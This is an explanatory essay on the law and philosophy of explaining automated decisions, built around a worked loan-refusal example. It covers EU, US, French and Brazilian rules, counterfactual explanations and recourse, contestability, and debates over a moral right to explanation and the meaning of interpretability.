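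A worker can ask the platform to explain any decision that an automated system takes or supports. The platform must also provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the worker doesn't ask. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

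The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, so a right to explanation limited to solely automated decisions would have excluded the decisions that matter most to drivers. The contact person may also help workers understand an explanation, much as Oregon State's review procedure did in DARPA's programme.

### The reasons an American lender must give

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress expected lenders to find it harder to discriminate if they had to state their reasons. The duty applies whether a loan officer, a model or both made the decision.

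Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

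The commentary also leaves lenders some choice in how to identify the principal reasons, and different methods can produce different lists. Lenders may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

The applicant who scored 29 loses 15 points for length of residence, 12 for debt and 10 for income when compared with the average for all applicants. The bank would list the reasons in that order. Suppose that people who barely pass have an average income of 35, a debt of 13 and two years at their address, which gives a score of 41. Compared with them, the applicant loses 10 points for income and 5 for length of residence, but gains 3 for having less debt. Income now comes first and debt is no longer listed. Both lists are true, and the commentary accepts both methods, but an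 applicant might regret having moved house after reading the first list and ask for a pay rise after reading the second.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex algorithms in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In the 2023 circular, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else.

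The circulars are guidance, which the Bureau has become much more willing to withdraw. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But withdrawing either circular would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models.

### Systems that a public body may not use

French constitutional law goes further, because it can prevent a public body from using a system as the sole basis for a decision. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether legislation complies with the constitution, accepted a bill's provision letting public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, subject to several conditions. One is that the body must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail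 and intelligibly, how it applied to them.

A public body therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval, or if the body cannot disclose the algorithm's principles of operation without revealing a protected secret. A neural network that no longer changes after training might not fall under the first prohibition, but the body would still have to explain the result in detail, which could be difficult.

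The body can avoid these limits by having an official make the decision with the algorithm's help, but it still has duties under the French administrative code. Since September 2017, a person who asks can learn how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it processed, and where the data came from. The body must also disclose the parameters and any weights applied to the person's case, and the operations the algorithm carried out, unless a legally protected secret prevents it. This is close to what the Vienna court's expert wanted for CK, the customer refused a €10 phone contract, and more than the EU Court of Justice guaranteed her.

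Brazil's data protection law requires controllers to give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind a solely automated decision, but lets them withhold trade secrets. If a controller refuses on that ground, the national authority may audit the system for discrimination, though the applicant who asked for an explanation may still not get one.

### One refusal under different laws

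These laws differ mainly in the kind of account they require. American law requires a list of reasons. The GDPR and the French rules require an account of the procedure, while Article 86 of the AI Act requires an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an account of both the procedure and the system's role.

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing the applicant who scored 29, and an employee reads the file and agrees. A list of reasons might read "length of residence, debt, income". The list is short enough for anyone to use, and it might prompt the applicant to check whether the bank has the right address history. It would not show that a model was involved or how heavily each factor counted.

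An account of the procedure would describe how the bank adds points for income and years at the address, subtracts points for debt and compares the total with a pass mark. Even an applicant whose data are all correct could use this to object to the rule. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, such an account is much harder to give than a list of reasons, and it may be too general to show what decided a particular case.

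In an account of the system's role, the bank would tell the applicant that the model recommended refusal and that the employee could overrule it. The applicant would learn whether anyone exercised judgement, but might not learn why the score was 29. This kind of account is easier to check, because a regulator can count how often the bank's employees depart from the model's recommendations. To check a list of reasons or an account of the procedure, the regulator needs access to the model.

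None of these laws expressly requires the bank to tell the applicant that another £5,500 of income would have been enough.

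## Explanation by what would have changed the result

A bank gives a counterfactual explanation when it tells a refused applicant that another £5,500 of income would have been enough for approval. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation in 2017. They wanted organisations to provide one whenever a person asks, for approvals as well as refusals, and whether or not an employee took part in the decision. The EU Court of Justice has since accepted that such information could satisfy the GDPR (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, paragraph 62).

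Wachter and colleagues say counterfactual explanations should help people understand why they got a particular decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what they could change to get a better result in future. They argue that none of these purposes requires explaining the inside of the model. A counterfactual mentions only facts about the applicant, whereas even the small neural network they trained as a demonstration had 941 weights, which would mean nothing to most applicants.

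### Finding the nearest approval

The method searches for an altered version of the applicant, x′, that gets the required score while differing as little as possible from the real applicant, x. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the real and the altered applicant. The first term is a penalty for missing the required score, and the second is a penalty for changing the applicant's data. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty. The software raises it step by step until the altered applicant's score is close enough to y′.

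To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by the spread of that feature:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, the bank takes the gap between each person's value and the median, then finds the median of those gaps. Dividing by MADₖ puts pounds and years on a common scale. It also makes a change count for less when people differ widely in that feature.

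Suppose the spreads for the three-factor loan formula are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years at the address, again with money in thousands. The applicant scored 29 and needs 40.

| Change that would reach 40 on its own | Spread | Distance | Attribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 more income | 10 | 0.55 | −10 |
| 3.67 less debt | 4 | 0.92 | −12 |
| 2.2 more years at the address | 2 | 1.1 | −15 |

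The method therefore selects income, the feature with the smallest attribution. When λ is 0.01, the best altered applicant earns only 4.25 more and scores 37.5. The score rises to 39.75 when λ is 0.1 and to 39.975 when λ is 1, where the extra income is almost exactly 5.5.

Combining changes does not reduce the distance here. Making up half the shortfall with income and half with debt gives a distance of 0.73, more than changing income alone. Wachter and colleagues chose to add up the sizes of the changes rather than their squares partly because the result then usually involves only one or two features and is easy to put into a sentence.

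### How the distance decides the answer

The explanation can change even if the model and the applicant stay the same. If the bank's customers had more similar incomes, with a spread of 5 instead of 10, the distance for income would double to 1.1 and the bank would name debt instead. If the bank squared the scaled changes before adding them up, the nearest approval would combine about £3,400 more income, £820 less debt and four more months at the address, and this explanation would be as true as the other two.

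A badly chosen distance can also give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained their network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the answer changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's to −1.6. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even an impossible change in them counted as small. Scaling by the median absolute deviation left the first student's grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

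Scaling puts features in common units, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the spread of a feature does not show how hard it is to change. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's might put the figure at $10,000. A better measure would be the money, time or effort the applicant would need to make the change, but this differs from person to person, and the bank usually does not know it.

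### Who chooses among the possible explanations

Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the bank has to choose which ones to give the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the bank a new kind of power over the applicant. For example, the bank also sets the interest rate, so it has to decide which loan the explanation should lead to. It could describe the change that would get the applicant the loan that earns the bank the most, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper one.

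The usual methods also leave out other forms of counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. An extra £5,500 of income would be sufficient to get the loan but isn't necessary, because the applicant could pay off debt instead. An applicant who is told only about income may not realise this.

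Wachter and colleagues propose offering several different counterfactuals and letting people choose the one that suits them. This would help the loan applicant a good deal, but it makes the model harder to keep secret. Suppose the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum of the three features. They can then work out the whole rule, using the three changes in the table to find that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 5 and their own data to find the pass mark. Working out a complex model would take many more counterfactuals, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about copying or manipulation to limit how much people can explore.

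The bank could instead tailor a single explanation to the applicant. To do this well, it would need information about the applicant's health, family and plans, which few people would want a lender to collect. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. This would cost lenders little and would let a regulator spot one that always recommends its most profitable loan. They also suggest a legal duty to choose explanations in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

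### From a changed number to something a person can do

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing their own situation. A counterfactual gives a target, such as an income of £35,500, but the applicant still has to find a way to reach it, and whatever they do may change other features too.

Suppose the applicant moves to another town for a job that pays £5,500 more. Income rises to 35.5, but years at the address fall to zero, so the score is 71 + 0 − 36 = 35 and the bank refuses again. If the applicant instead stays at the same address for two more years and gets a £500 rise, the score is 61 + 15 − 36 = 40 and the bank approves the loan. An applicant whose explanation mentions only income would not know that moving also lowers the score. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with length of employment, which starts again from zero when someone changes jobs.

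Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for actions instead of altered data. In their example, a bank lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Ordinary counterfactuals would recommend a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary:

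savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. For this applicant, U is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000 and U stays the same, savings rise to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough, less than half of what the counterfactual recommended.

The general method follows the same steps. It uses the person's data to work out the individual factors such as U, changes the feature the person would act on, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks the new decision. It then picks the successful action that requires the least effort. The method also treats features differently according to whether people can change them. People can act on a bank balance directly, but they can change a credit score only through something else, such as paying off a debt, and they cannot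 change their race.

Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the ordinary method's advice was to be six years older, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the ordinary recommendations took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. Those figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort. They also depend on causal equations estimated by fitting straight lines to the data, and the advice may fail if those equations are wrong.

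The main weakness of the causal approach is its need for a full causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a model is often unavailable and that recourse cannot be guaranteed without one, although a later method can find actions that will probably work when only the direction of the causal links is known. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out partly because they are so hard to build and to explain to a layperson. A simple warning that moving house would lower their score might be more useful to the loan applicant than an elaborate model of how people live.

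### Advice that has to last

Following the advice takes time, and the bank may replace its model in the meantime. If the bank raises the pass mark to 45, an applicant who has reached an income of £35,500 scores 40 and is refused again.

One response is "robust" recourse, which means recommending a change large enough to work under most of the models the bank might adopt. In the loan example, 8,000 more income would still be enough with a pass mark of 45. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) examines what happened to such advice after a model update, in 7,020 simulated runs on 39 datasets. The more robust the advice, the harder it is to follow and the more it pushes everyone towards the profile of people who already succeed. Those people tend to belong to the majority, so robust advice widens the gap between groups.

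Ganesh and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on applicants. A lender that updates its model can usually choose among several that are about equally accurate, so it could pick one that keeps more of its earlier advice valid. This is fairer, but it doesn't protect every individual. Wachter and colleagues suggest a contract that would, in which the organisation promises the better result to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. A lender that does so may later have to lend to someone its newer model would reject.

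The advice can also fail while the model stays the same. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who is told to raise the balance to $14,000. Without noticing, most people would make three assumptions about this advice:

- *Monotonicity*: going further than the advice does no harm, so a balance of $16,000 would also be enough.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice still works if other things change a little, for example because the applicant is 34 by the time the money is there. Formally, each feature has a lower and an upper limit around its recommended value, and the model approves everyone who falls within all the limits.
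- *Stability around the input*: people similar to the applicant would get the same refusal, and the same change would win them approval.

An ordinary counterfactual does not show whether these assumptions hold. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the model behaves elsewhere.

The smallest change that would reverse a refusal is also the easiest to undo. An income of £35,500 puts the loan applicant exactly on the pass mark, so any new debt would lead to a refusal. An income of £37,500 gives a score of 44, which leaves room for about £1,300 of extra debt. An applicant who is told only the minimum income does not know that it leaves no room for new debt.

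Günther and colleagues propose that the bank add this information in an "explanation card". Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The card tells the applicant that the system refused the loan because they have no savings, and recommends opening a savings account with 100 DM. It then sets out how far the advice holds:

- It remains valid if savings go above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
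- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of dependants might lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

The applicant learns which plans are safe and which they would need to check with the bank again. The condition about the checking account is especially useful, since few people would guess that opening one could make them lose the loan. A second card, for a model that predicts income, lists a master's degree and a longer working week as recommended changes, with a warning that the advice may fail for someone who goes beyond a master's.

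Decision trees make such cards easy to produce because a tree reaches each result through a series of thresholds, which supply the limits directly. A neural network has no such series of thresholds, so a bank that uses one would have to find the limits another way. For some models, the card will show that the advice holds only within a tiny range, which may disappoint the applicant but is better than false confidence. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants understand the cards or make better plans with them.

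### Showing that the decision was wrong

Everything so far concerns someone who accepts the refusal and wants a different answer next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this from contesting a past decision. To contest a decision, people need enough information to justify demanding that the organisation revoke it. They also have to find the error themselves, whereas the developer has to show that the model is reliable in general.

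Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help here too. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of data items about a person, and a counterfactual shows which ones mattered. If the bank says that a higher income would have changed the result, the applicant knows to check the income figure. The simple method, which ignores causal links, even suits this purpose, because correcting a typing error in one record leaves the others unchanged.

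But this works only if the error is in the feature the counterfactual changes. Suppose the applicant's debt is really £8,000 and someone at the bank typed £12,000. The correct score is 60 + 5 − 24 = 41, so the bank should have approved the loan. The counterfactual is still a higher income, because that is the nearest change. The applicant checks the income figure, finds it correct, and tries to earn another £5,500 that they never needed. An American lender's list of reasons ("length of residence, debt, income") would have helped this applicant more, because it would have prompted them to check the debt. Huang and Grote also think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

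An applicant may also object to the rule itself. Someone who thinks a bank should not consider length of residence needs to know that it did, and a counterfactual about income hides this. The features useful for advice are often not the ones needed for a complaint. A method designed for recourse leaves out race because nobody can change it, but a victim of discrimination needs to know that race affected the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could persuade people that a decision was within their control when it depended on who they are.

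For the two Black students in the law school example, the nearest counterfactual that gave an average prediction raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white, which is direct evidence that the model used race. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score, although the same model produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

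A bank could serve both purposes by giving two explanations. One would be chosen for how easily the applicant can act on it, and the other would list every feature that could have changed the result, including those nobody can alter. This is simple with three features, but with hundreds the list could be too long to use.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing. The applicant with the mistyped debt could enter their true details, see the model approve them, and have strong evidence that the bank had used wrong data. Someone who suspects that length of residence counted against them could change only that and watch the result. The person with the complaint chooses what to test, and the limit on queries gives the bank's formula some protection. The bank would also have to keep a copy of the model that made the decision, because testing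 a newer version would not show what went wrong with the old one.

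## Why a person might be owed an explanation at all

The law can require an explanation without settling why anyone is morally owed one. The reason matters in practice because it determines what the explanation has to contain. If a bank owes someone it refused a loan help with planning, it should tell them what would make a loan more likely. If it owes them a chance to catch mistakes, it should tell them which facts it relied on, including facts they can't change.

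### Planning by the rules and pointing to errors

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most developed argument for a moral right to explanation. Vredenburgh argues that a right limits what decision-makers may do, and that people have one only if the limit protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

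The interest at stake is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court that condemns him. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which began using a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

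The right applies only to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as a court or a private company that controls something people need. Lenders qualify in a society where people depend on credit to study or buy a home.

Vredenburgh concludes that such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. It covers causes in the population rather than how the model scored one applicant, so it differs from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

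Kyle Behm's case shows why people need reasons as well as evidence. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known how to interpret the score. Likewise, someone who loses a job offer over a poor credit score may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

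To meet this standard, the bank would tell the refused applicant its scoring rule and pass mark, why it counts each factor, and what generally helps people repay. The applicant could then plan ahead and object to the use of length of residence. They would not necessarily learn that £5,500 more income would have been enough to pass.

Knowing the general rule can also expose errors in individual cases. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that assumed people earned their income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own case. But that error was in the rule itself.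 If the bank has mistyped the applicant's debt, publishing the scoring rule won't reveal the error unless the applicant also sees the data.

The main difficulty is that a simple description may be too crude to use, while a detailed one may be too expensive to produce and too hard to understand. Vredenburgh proposes a simple account of the rules, together with experts who help people use it free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also spot patterns that no single applicant would notice.

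If even this is impossible, Vredenburgh would allow more abstract explanations for decisions about who gets benefits such as jobs. For serious harms and for entitlements such as credit, a system is unacceptable if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. The argument assumes that computer scientists can cheaply extract simple and sufficiently accurate rules from most complex models. If they can't, many more lenders would have to give up their models.

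### Respect, public power and due consideration

Other philosophers, including Rubel, Castro and Pham in *What we informationally owe each other*, argue that people are owed information about algorithmic systems out of respect for their autonomy, their capacity to direct their own lives. This can apply even when the person can't change the result. In an example from Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), an insurer rejects a patient's request because of an existing illness. The patient can't remove the illness but can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. If explanations are owed for this reason, they have to include the facts that mattered most, whether or not the person can act on them. The loan applicant should be told about length of residence, and advice about income alone would be inadequate.

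In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) argue that trust and informed consent support a right to an explanation after a decision. Under such a right, a bank would have to account for what it did with the information a loan applicant entrusted to it. A general description of its lending policy would not be enough.

MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a further argument, about public power, from the philosopher Seth Lazar. He holds that people must be able to know how those in power govern them, and to challenge it, which opaque systems threaten to make impossible. The explanation is owed to the public that authorises the power, and it must show that those who hold the power have proper authority and use it legitimately. The argument fits a tax office or a court better than a single bank, though a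 credit agency whose scores decide most of a country's loans comes closer. The public would need to know who set the pass mark and how the results differ between groups, but this would not tell the applicant why they scored 29.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, doubt that decision-makers have extensive duties to disclose information. Employers arguably don't owe every unsuccessful candidate an account of their reasoning. A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if the judge openly admits it, by failing to give the defendant due consideration. Giving due consideration means using a procedure that responds properly to the person's moral claims.

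Some of these claims concern which evidence a decision-maker uses. Suppose a defendant has a long criminal record, but a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused the crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. A risk score that leaves out this testimony will still be high, and a judge who relies on the score alone treats the defendant unfairly, however accurate the score is on average. Decision-makers must also disregard some evidence even when it predicts well. Amazon abandoned a recruitment system after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". An organisation using an opaque model may be unable to tell whether the model relies on such evidence.

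Grant and colleagues add that people must make some decisions themselves. They imagine replacing jurors with software that follows the same rules of reasoning as they do and perfectly predicts how each would vote. The verdicts would be the same, but no fellow citizen would have weighed the case and taken responsibility for it. If replacing the jurors is wrong, no explanation of the software would make it right.

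The duty of due consideration therefore requires the *bank* to understand its model. Before using the model, the bank would need to know that longer residence improves an applicant's chances, and to ask whether this unfairly disadvantages recent immigrants. It would also need a way to consider a letter from an applicant who had moved for a permanent job. The applicant might see none of this work. But someone with no information about how the bank decided can't tell whether it considered the applicant properly, so the duty still supports disclosure, at least to an independent inspector.

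### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people usually have no such right. They examine three versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify their rules in terms all citizens could accept), and a right to an account of a whole automated system. They find these rights superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what matters. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies that rest on social or natural science.

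The loan example strongly supports this argument, because real complaints can be addressed without anyone explaining how the model produced the score. If the bank has the wrong debt figure, the applicant can find the mistake by seeing their data and have an employee correct it. If the bank discriminates, statistics on thousands of applicants will show this better than an explanation of one refusal. If the applicant wants help with planning, a debt adviser may be more useful than the bank.

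Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. This is the weaker part of their argument, because courts let every convicted defendant appeal even if most convictions are sound, since nobody knows in advance which ones are not. Nobody knows in advance which refusals are wrong either, and a refused applicant might not ask for a review without some sign that theirs was. Rarity matters more if explanations are expensive, so the argument is stronger against requiring an expensive analysis of a neural network than against requiring a short statement of the main factors.

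Others hold that people are owed correct and fair decisions, not explanations of them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out this position before criticising it. The best examples for the position come from medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital rejects an accurate but opaque system for a less accurate one it can explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Fairness does not necessarily require explanations either, since auditors can find bias by comparing results across groups.

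Taylor also recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, but for a different reason. People who ask for an explanation often want to know the reasons for a decision, and an opaque system may not provide anything that counts as a reason. On the outcomes view, the bank owes the applicant a well-tested procedure that makes few errors and distributes them fairly. The bank could publish an audit without telling the applicant anything about their own case.

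Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually acts on its output. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Anyone who cares about outcomes therefore has to look at how people use the system. Buijsman concludes that it is the final decision that needs an explanation. A loan officer who examines the file and can defend a refusal without mentioning the model's score would meet this requirement, even if the model was opaque and had helped with the decision.

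The outcomes view also offers little to people whom a good procedure judges wrongly. A bank that wrongly refuses only 2% of applicants may have an excellent system, but those applicants still have a claim to correction. They could learn from the audit that such mistakes happen, but it wouldn't help them discover that they had suffered one.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means saying what caused it, while justifying it means saying why it was right or lawful. A typing error can explain a refusal but can't justify it. A bank may also have a good reason to refuse an applicant, even if that reason played no part in its decision.

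Górski reads the EU right to explanation as covering a legal justification, and proposes "justifiable" AI as a better standard than explainable AI. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge has to give legal grounds for a decision, but isn't expected to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. Nor can the judge merely say that an expert witness had decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

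An adequate justification would state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in a logical argument. The bank might write that the applicant's debts equal 40% of their income, that its lending policy treats this as too risky, and that it has therefore refused the loan. Most people would find this more useful than a list of attributions, and they could dispute each step.

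The letter could still mislead them. With the same income and debt but four years at the address, the applicant would have scored 60 + 20 − 36 = 44 and received the loan. The bank has given a respectable reason but left out a fact that changed the outcome, and that fact is the one it would find hardest to defend. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications if given the facts of the case, the output of technical explanation methods and a set of logical rules, but warns that they can present false information as fact. Without reliable information about the actual decision, a model could write a convincing defence of almost any refusal.

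A justification therefore answers the applicant's complaint only if the bank acted on the reasons it gives. Checking this requires a causal explanation, even if only an auditor sees it.

### Whether machines should face a stricter test than people

A human loan officer can't fully explain their own thinking either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. We usually accept the reasons people give for their decisions, even though those reasons don't reveal the mental processes involved, which may include hunches they can't put into words.

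Zerilli and colleagues would expect the same kind of explanation for an AI's decision as for a person's. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, whereas the *design stance* explains it by how the system works. In their view, a bank should tell a loan applicant roughly what a loan officer would say, for instance that they have high debts and have only recently moved. It need not describe the inside of the model.

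Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard than people. The first concerns faults in design. Before the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing. That description does not identify the fault engineers needed to fix, which was the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Engineers can also inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does.

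The design of a system can matter to a loan applicant too. Suppose a bank's software enters one year at the current address whenever a customer's earlier records are missing. A loan officer might then tell a customer who has lived there for ten years, "You have only recently moved," which is false. A useful explanation would describe how the software handles missing records.

The second argument is that some models have no reasons that we can put into ordinary words. An image classifier might rely on a quantity such as x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. Nobody knows what belief this would represent. An approximate translation might sound sensible, but we could not check whether it captured the model's actual basis for the result. The argument weakens as researchers learn to interpret such quantities, and they can now assign a main meaning to many more neurons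 than they could in 2021, at least in one early language model.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks the case against stricter standards for AI into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Grant and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the second. They accept that human opacity is also a moral problem, but point out that organisations often have a third option, a simple model that predicts about as well as an opaque one and often better than human experts. If the bank could use its three-factor formula with little loss of accuracy, the opacity of loan officers does not excuse its choice of a neural network.

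Some reasons for letting people keep their reasoning private may not apply to software. Grant and colleagues note that secret deliberation protects jurors from manipulation, but a model of a juror doesn't need that protection.

A single standard for people and models can still be high. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. With a model, the bank can also test a stated reason, such as the applicant's length of residence, by changing that detail and running the application again, which it can't do with a loan officer who has already seen the file.

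## The charge that interpretability has no clear meaning

Someone who calls the three-factor loan formula interpretable may mean that it is short, that each weight makes sense, or that an applicant could use it to challenge a refusal. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton concluded from the literature that they did not share an unwritten definition either, so the word was ill-defined and claims about it were only "quasi-scientific".

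### Five aims behind one word

Researchers normally judge a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Lipton infers that anyone who also asks for an interpretation wants something this comparison misses. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to find productive staff and to be lawful and ethical, but law and ethics are hard to express as a number that training can maximise. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

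Trust is the vaguest reason given for wanting interpretability. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, good test results are enough without an interpretation. It may also mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they would, even if they can't understand how it works, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision.

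Researchers interested in causality hope to learn about the world from a model. A model that links smoking with lung cancer can suggest a hypothesis, but an unrecorded factor might cause both, so scientists still have to test the hypothesis.

Transferability means that the model keeps working when conditions change. In a well-known case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. Borrowers can also change the conditions themselves, since asking for a higher credit limit improves their debt ratio without making them any better able to repay.

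An informative explanation helps a person make a decision. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which can be useful even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. Those cases would not help a regulator who wants to know whether the model discriminates by race.

Lipton also says that to contest a decision, people need an explanation whose claims could turn out to be false, and some way to change the decision if they do. In 2016, little published work on interpretability dealt with this.

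### When a linear model is no easier to read

Lipton distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works. A model can be transparent in three ways. It is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, weight and step has a plain meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for instance whether we can prove that it will settle on a single best solution.

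| | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor loan formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a standard fitting method |
| Weighted sum of 500 engineered features | No | Often not | Yes, unless some features duplicate others |
| Deep neural network using raw data | No | The inputs usually, the internal parts often not | No |
| Human loan officer | No | No | No |

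Engineered features are quantities that people calculate from the raw data, such as the logarithm of a customer's average balance divided by the number of late payments. A linear model (a weighted sum) often needs many of them to match a neural network. Lipton cites a medical example in which linear models came close to a network's performance only by giving up decomposability. The network used lightly processed data, so at least its inputs kept their ordinary meaning.

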